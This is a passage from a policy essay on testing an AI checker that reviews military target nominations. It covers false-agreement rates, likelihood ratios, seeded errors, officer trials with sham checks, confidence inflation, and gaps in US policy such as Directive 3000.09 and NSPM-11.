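If a checker shows only its objections, officers still have to interpret the absence of any. Coverage ratings help missile warning crews with a similar problem. In the instruction that Hayes examines, a sensor type's coverage is rated green if it covers at least 75% of the threat area, yellow from 25% to just under 75%, and red below that. When the rating is red, the crew knows that an empty screen is very weak evidence that there is no threat. A targeting display could likewise show whether the checker had a recent image of the building and a good record in that kind of district.

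The signal that a system is working should also look different from the signal that it has found nothing. NORAD used to test its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. In June 1980, a faulty chip turned some of those zeros into an apparent attack. NORAD then switched to a message that reported only the state of the line. An AI checker whose default message was "no civilian use found" could make the opposite mistake, because a failed search would look like a completed one.

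### One building, from start to finish

Suppose an analyst thinks a three-storey building is a militia headquarters. Under the old procedure, a model reads the analyst's file and the brief includes the line "AI check: concurs". In the redesigned check, the analyst first records the judgement, how confident they are in it (85%), and the evidence for it. The evidence is intercepted calls from May and a satellite image from March. Similar judgements by this analyst have been right 70% of the time.

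The software removes the analyst's label and sends the checker the building's coordinates, along with those of several ordinary buildings nearby. The checker can use a new satellite image and local directories, but not the analyst's file. It must report any sign of civilian or protected use, how it confirmed that it has the right building, and what its sources don't show. If clouds hide the building in the new image, the checker returns "cannot judge", the commander's confidence stays at 70%, and staff request another image.

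In this example, the new image is clear and the checker finds no civilian use. The commander receives this record:

| Entry | What the brief shows |
| --- | --- |
| Judgement before the check | Militia headquarters, 85% confident; similar judgements were right 70% of the time |
| Analyst's evidence | Intercepted calls from May, satellite image from March |
| Checker's evidence | Satellite image from yesterday, two local directories |
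| Result | No civilian use found |
| Limits | Cannot see inside; has no information about visitors at night |
| Record on similar buildings | Finds civilian use in 80% of cases where analysts were wrong; wrongly reports it in 10% of cases where they were right |
| Number of queries | One |

The checker fails to find civilian use in 90% of the cases where analysts were right and 20% of those where they were wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 4.5. Finding no civilian use therefore justifies raising confidence from 70% to about 91%. If the checker had only the directories, and they listed few local clinics, the same result would justify a much smaller rise.

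Now suppose the image shows a line of people at the door and a vehicle that might be an ambulance. Given the checker's track record, this finding lowers confidence from 70% to about 23%. The strike pauses automatically, and an officer who didn't make the original judgement opens the image. The analyst can respond, but can't clear the objection by rewording the query. The officer asks a surveillance team to watch the entrance the next morning.

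If the team sees patients arriving, staff take the building off the list and attach a dispute to its database record, with the new images as evidence. If the team sees armed men collecting pay and radios, the commander can approve the strike a day late, with evidence that neither the analyst nor the checker had at the start.

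## How to test a checker before relying on its agreement

The brief in the last example gives the checker's record on similar buildings. Someone has to measure that record on cases with known answers, and even a good record doesn't show how officers behave once they have the checker. A force therefore needs to test the checker alone and also test officers using it. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of an AI system may not match its performance in operations.

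### Scores that hide a useless check

Suppose analysts have judged 1,000 buildings to be military and are right about 950 of them. A buyer compares two checkers on these cases.

| | Always agrees | Sometimes objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees with correct judgements | 950 of 950 | 855 of 950 |
| Agrees with wrong judgements | 50 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Raw agreement with analysts | 100% | 86.5% |
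| Overall accuracy | 95% | 89.5% |
| Likelihood ratio of agreement | 1 | 4.5 |

The first checker has higher raw agreement and accuracy than the second, but its agreement is worthless as evidence that the analyst is right, because it never objects. The second checker catches 40 of the analyst's 50 mistakes, but it also raises 95 wrong objections, which lower its accuracy. Accuracy is even more misleading when analysts are good, because a checker that never objects then has fewer mistakes to miss. The tester should split the cases by whether the analyst was right and report the checker's agreement rate for each group.

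### Finding enough wrong judgements

The false agreement rate is harder to measure because it requires a supply of human mistakes. Some can be found in investigations of past strikes and in nominations that reviewers rejected, but a checker may do worse on mistakes that nobody noticed. A language model was also probably trained on accounts of famous cases, such as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, so it could object to those targets without using anything in the file.

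A force can collect more mistakes for the test by giving analysts files on buildings whose use it already knows, perhaps in its own country or an ally's, and keeping the files they get wrong. If analysts call one civilian building in ten military, 590 files on civilian buildings will yield about 59 mistakes. These mistakes are especially useful because they fooled an analyst, although a clinic in a friendly country may not look much like one in a war zone.

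Seeding errors takes less work than collecting real ones. A tester takes a sound file and replaces the current image with an old one, or moves the coordinates to the next block. But planted mistakes may be too easy to catch. Suppose a checker agrees with 2% of obvious mistakes, such as targeting a hospital with a red cross on its roof, and 50% of subtle ones. If 90 of 100 seeded errors are obvious, the measured false agreement rate is about 7%. If four fifths of analysts' real mistakes are subtle, the rate in use will be about 40%. If the checker also agrees with 90% of correct judgments, the likelihood ratio for its agreement would be about 2.2, not the 13 that the test implied.

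Testers can check whether seeded errors resemble real ones by mixing the two and asking experienced analysts to pick out the seeded ones. They should also compare the checker's false agreement rate on the two groups. A large gap means the seeded errors are a poor substitute for real ones.

### Why 59 mistakes

Suppose a force wants to show that a checker's false agreement rate is below 5%. If the rate were exactly 5%, the checker would object to any one mistake with probability 0.95, and to all of n independent mistakes with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 mistakes and 4.8% for 59. A checker with a rate of 5% or more would therefore object to all 59 less than one time in twenty. If the checker does object to all 59, the force can conclude with 95% statistical confidence that its rate is below 5%.

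A single false agreement raises the number needed considerably.

| To show that the rate is below | Mistakes needed with no false agreement | Mistakes needed with one false agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Testers have to choose the number of cases beforehand. If they add cases each time the checker errs, until the total looks good, the 95% figure no longer holds. The mistakes also have to be separate, because ten photographs of one compound are closer to one case than to ten.

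Fifty-nine cases is a minimum, and a good checker can easily fail a test that small. A checker that agrees with 2% of wrong judgements has only a 30% chance of objecting to all 59. A bad checker can also pass by objecting to everything or answering "cannot judge" every time. The force therefore also needs to measure how often the checker agrees with correct judgements and how often it declines to answer.

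Many checkers will agree with well over 5% of mistakes, judging by the errors that leading models share. For those checkers, the test should estimate the rate. If a checker agrees with 12 of 59 mistakes, the best estimate is about 20%, with a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 32%. If it also agrees with 90% of correct judgments, the likelihood ratio could be anywhere from 2.8 to 7.5. A commander who starts at 70% confidence could then justify anything from 87% to 95% after the checker agrees, and the brief should give that range or its lower end.

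A force also needs to measure the rates separately for each kind of target, age of data and operating condition, such as cloud cover or a shortage of time. With four kinds of target, three ages of data and two conditions, there are 24 combinations, and 59 mistakes for each makes 1,416 in total. If analysts make one mistake per ten civilian buildings, they would have to judge more than 14,000 civilian buildings. A force is unlikely to do that, but it can test the combinations where a mistake would kill the most people, use a statistical model to pool information from similar combinations, and mark the rest "untested".

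Pooling all the mistakes can hide how little the test shows about one type. If only five of the 59 mistakes involved clinics and the checker caught all five, the results would still be compatible with a false agreement rate for clinics of up to about 45%.

Test results apply only to the version of the checker and the set of inputs tested. If officers will be able to show the checker the analyst's reasoning or ask it again, the test has to include those uses. Changing the model or rewording the prompt requires at least a partial retest.

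### A trial with officers

Anna Mysyshyn, an AI governance researcher, told the September 2026 congressional hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", Oliverio reports. Mysyshyn questioned whether a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm, which an exercise can test.

The officers in the exercise judge files on buildings whose use the organisers know. The organisers randomly assign each officer to work with no AI check, the real check, or a sham check that agrees at random, like the robot in the drone experiments. The sham should agree as often overall as the real checker does. Otherwise, a difference between the groups might only reflect how many agreements they saw.

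Each officer should stay in one group throughout, because part of the effect comes from knowing that a check will follow. Officers who expected a check on only some files might carry habits from one kind of file to the other.

The sham group shows how much reassurance comes from the word "agrees" alone. It therefore also shows what would happen if the real checker lost its image feed and nobody noticed. The organisers should use the sham only in an exercise and tell the participants about it afterwards.

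### Measuring confidence inflation

Before seeing the check and again after, each officer estimates the probability that the building is military. A probability is clearer than the vague scale from "not at all" to "extremely" sure, which left the drone results open to two interpretations.

Percentage points are a poor unit for the change. Going from 50% to 60% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, while going from 89% to 99% takes a ratio of about 12, though both are ten points. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, avoid this problem. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, so it adds the ratio's logarithm to the log-odds. For an officer who judges a building to be military and sees the checker agree,

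confidence inflation = (log-odds after − log-odds before) − log(likelihood ratio of agreement)

The table gives invented results for a checker with a ratio of 4.

| Group | Before | After | Change in log-odds | Change the check warrants | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No check, second look only | 70% | 73% | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Real check agrees | 70% | 95% | 2.10 | 1.39 | 0.71 |
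| Sham check agrees | 70% | 85% | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 |

Officers who had no check gained 0.15 from looking at the file again. Subtracting that leaves an inflation of 0.56 for the real check and 0.74 for the sham. The real check raised confidence by more percentage points than the sham did, but most of that rise was justified. Officers treated the real check's agreement as about 1.8 times as strong as it was, and they treated the sham's random answer as evidence with a ratio of about 2.1.

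The same calculation applies to objections. If a checker agrees with 80% of correct judgements and 20% of wrong ones, its objection should lower an officer's log-odds by 1.39, which takes confidence from 70% to 37%. An officer who drops only to 60% has moved by 0.44, an underreaction that a trial recording only agreements would miss.

An answer of 100% has infinite log-odds, so the organisers have to cap answers, say at 99%. A checker also tends to agree on easier files, where a second look might help more even without the checker. To account for this, the organisers should run the checker on the no-check group's files too, without showing anyone the result, and compare the cases where it agreed with those where it would have agreed. The ratio may also depend on how sure the officer was at the start. If the checker shares the errors that officers make most confidently, its agreement is the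 weakest evidence when they feel surest, so with enough data the organisers should calculate the ratio separately for confident and hesitant judgements.

### Attention and decisions

A check can make officers careless as well as inflate their confidence. Their first answers, given before the check arrives, show whether expecting it has this effect. If those answers are right 70% of the time when no check is coming and 60% of the time when one is, the check is making officers less accurate in a way that its agreement rates don't measure. The software should also log which images officers opened and how long they spent on them. Since people can look at an image without taking it in, the organisers could place a sign of civilian use in some files and see who mentions it.

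The organisers should also count both the strikes officers approve on civilian buildings and the strikes they withhold from military ones, because a check that led officers to withhold every strike would look perfect on the first count alone. Commanders and lawyers should decide how to weigh the two counts before they see the results.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrongful approvals from 10% to 5%, each group in a trial has to judge about 430 civilian buildings, and more if each officer's errors tend to cluster. Detecting a change in confidence will probably take far fewer, so a small exercise could show that a check inflates confidence without showing whether it prevents wrongful strikes.

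### When nobody learns what the building was

Outside an exercise, a force often can't score the check. Suppose it nominates 1,000 buildings, of which 900 are military and 100 civilian. The checker agrees with 760 of the correct nominations (84%) and 40 of the wrong ones (40%), so it is about 2.1 times as likely to agree with a correct nomination as with a wrong one. The force strikes those 800 buildings, drops the other 200, and later learns of only ten of the 40 civilian buildings it struck.

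The force's records now contain ten mistakes in 800 strikes, or about 1%, when the real figure is 5%. The records also make the false agreement rate look like 100%, because the checker agreed with every mistake that anyone discovered. The checker caught 60 others, but nobody went back to look at the buildings that the force didn't strike. Medical researchers have the same problem when only patients who test positive get a biopsy.

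The remedy is to follow up some of the dropped targets. If surveillance teams watched a random 50 of the 200, they would expect to find about 15 civilian buildings, which would give an estimate of 60 for the whole group. The sample has to be random because teams left to choose would probably pick the buildings easiest to observe. Some results will stay unknown, and the force should report how many.

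This takes surveillance hours that commanders will want for other things. It will also show that some of the dropped buildings are military after all, and commanders may value that information as much.

### Watching the checker in use

A checker's record can go out of date during a war, and a staff can detect this with seeded cases. If the staff reviews 100 files a day and one in 50 contains a seeded error, it will review about 60 seeded errors in a month. At a false agreement rate of 5%, the checker would agree with about three of them. If it agreed with twelve, the staff would know that something had changed, without having to learn the truth about any real target.

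A false target file inside a live targeting system is dangerous, however. The 1979 nuclear alarm began when simulated attack data reached real displays. Seeded files would need a software lock that stops them before anyone assigns a weapon, and an officer outside the targeting cell who knows which files are seeded. If the force can't guarantee both safeguards, it should run the seeded cases through a separate copy of the checker with the same current data. It could still measure the checker this way, but not how officers respond.

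Seeded cases can only contain mistakes a tester has thought of, but independent review of civilian harm can find others. The reviewers should come from outside the command that approved the strike and use sources the target file lacked, such as hospital records and residents. They should examine a random sample of strikes as well as those that prompted complaints. For each confirmed mistake, they would record whether the checker agreed, what information it had used, and how sure the commander was before and after seeing its result.

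In the United States, the formal basis for such reviews seems to still be in place. The Department of Defense's June memorandum, *DTM-26-001* (2026), lists the department's 2023 instruction on reducing and responding to civilian harm among its references. But after the staff cuts, few people may be left to do these reviews.

### What US policy requires

The main American policy, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires "realistic" testing against adversaries who adapt, further testing after software changes, and monitoring for changes in the operating environment that call for more tests. Those are sound requirements for a checker too. Before some autonomous weapons are fielded, senior officials must also verify that the interfaces and training have been shown to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". A trial with officers would be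 a natural way to show that, but the directive doesn't require one. Nor does it require measuring false agreement or how an AI's output affects a user's confidence. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. The directive does require AI testing in general terms.

It may not cover an AI check, because it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". A checker built into a weapon could fall under the rules for semi-autonomous weapons, a category that includes weapons that identify possible targets or alert an operator to them. A language model that reviews files in planning software probably falls outside those rules.

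The directive's central aim is to prevent "unintended engagements", defined as force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. This definition is also ambiguous when a commander is wrongly sure that a school is a headquarters, because the commander intends to hit that building but does not intend to hit a school. It seems more sensible to call the strike unintended, but a tester could consider only whether the commander meant to hit that building, and so never count such a strike as a failure.

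The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. Nearly two weeks after the deadline, Oliverio's report on the hearing still cited the 2023 version as the department's rule.

The same memorandum gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. They may classify the methods, so the public might never see them. The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". A checker that always agrees could meet that definition if the requirement were 95% accuracy and the analysts were right at least that often. The memorandum doesn't mention false agreement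 or users' confidence. It does propose a test range for national security AI, which would be a good place for the kind of trial described above.

Two lower-level Department of Defense documents contain more detailed rules. *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets procedures for testing AI-enabled systems in operational conditions, and *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier, developmental stage. Either could easily include a requirement to report both agreement rates. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 also requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the department already uses, and this framework could include the same requirement. Because it covers models and not only weapons, it could apply to a checker that Directive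 3000.09 leaves out.

### Proposals in Congress and abroad

Bills for fiscal year 2027 would widen the rules. The House Armed Services Committee's version would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, which could bring in software that checks targets (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a more detailed Senate committee draft that would write the directive's review process into law, set testing criteria, require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

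The records would help investigators determine whether a checker had examined separate evidence. The repository could also collect false agreements, but only if someone reported them. When a checker agrees with an analyst's mistake and a later reviewer catches it, staff might log only the analyst's error, or nothing, because the software may have worked as designed. The criteria Liang describes don't include false agreement or confidence. On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to put safeguards in the final bill.

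CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should define weapons to include software that selects targets and directs force, not just the drone or missile that delivers it. But its proposed definition still applies only to systems that act "without further intervention by a human operator". A checker that advises a commander would fall outside that definition, even if the commander followed its advice nearly every time. Just Security makes the broader point that autonomous weapons are only one kind of military AI that can harm civilians.

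The international debate has the same focus. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs American lawmakers, describes campaigns to regulate or ban lethal autonomous weapons and says international forums have not agreed on a definition of them. Limits on weapons that choose their own targets, even with strict testing requirements, would do little about an AI whose agreement makes a person more confident in a target they have already chosen.

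A short rule could require forces to test an AI checker before using it on real targets, and to publish the results or report them to an independent tester. The results would include how many wrong human judgements the checker was tested on, how many of those it agreed with, and how much its agreement changed officers' confidence compared with a sham check. In the United States, the obvious body to enforce this is the Pentagon's operational test office, which the Senate draft would put in charge of testing these systems. Liang reports that this year's Pentagon budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds.
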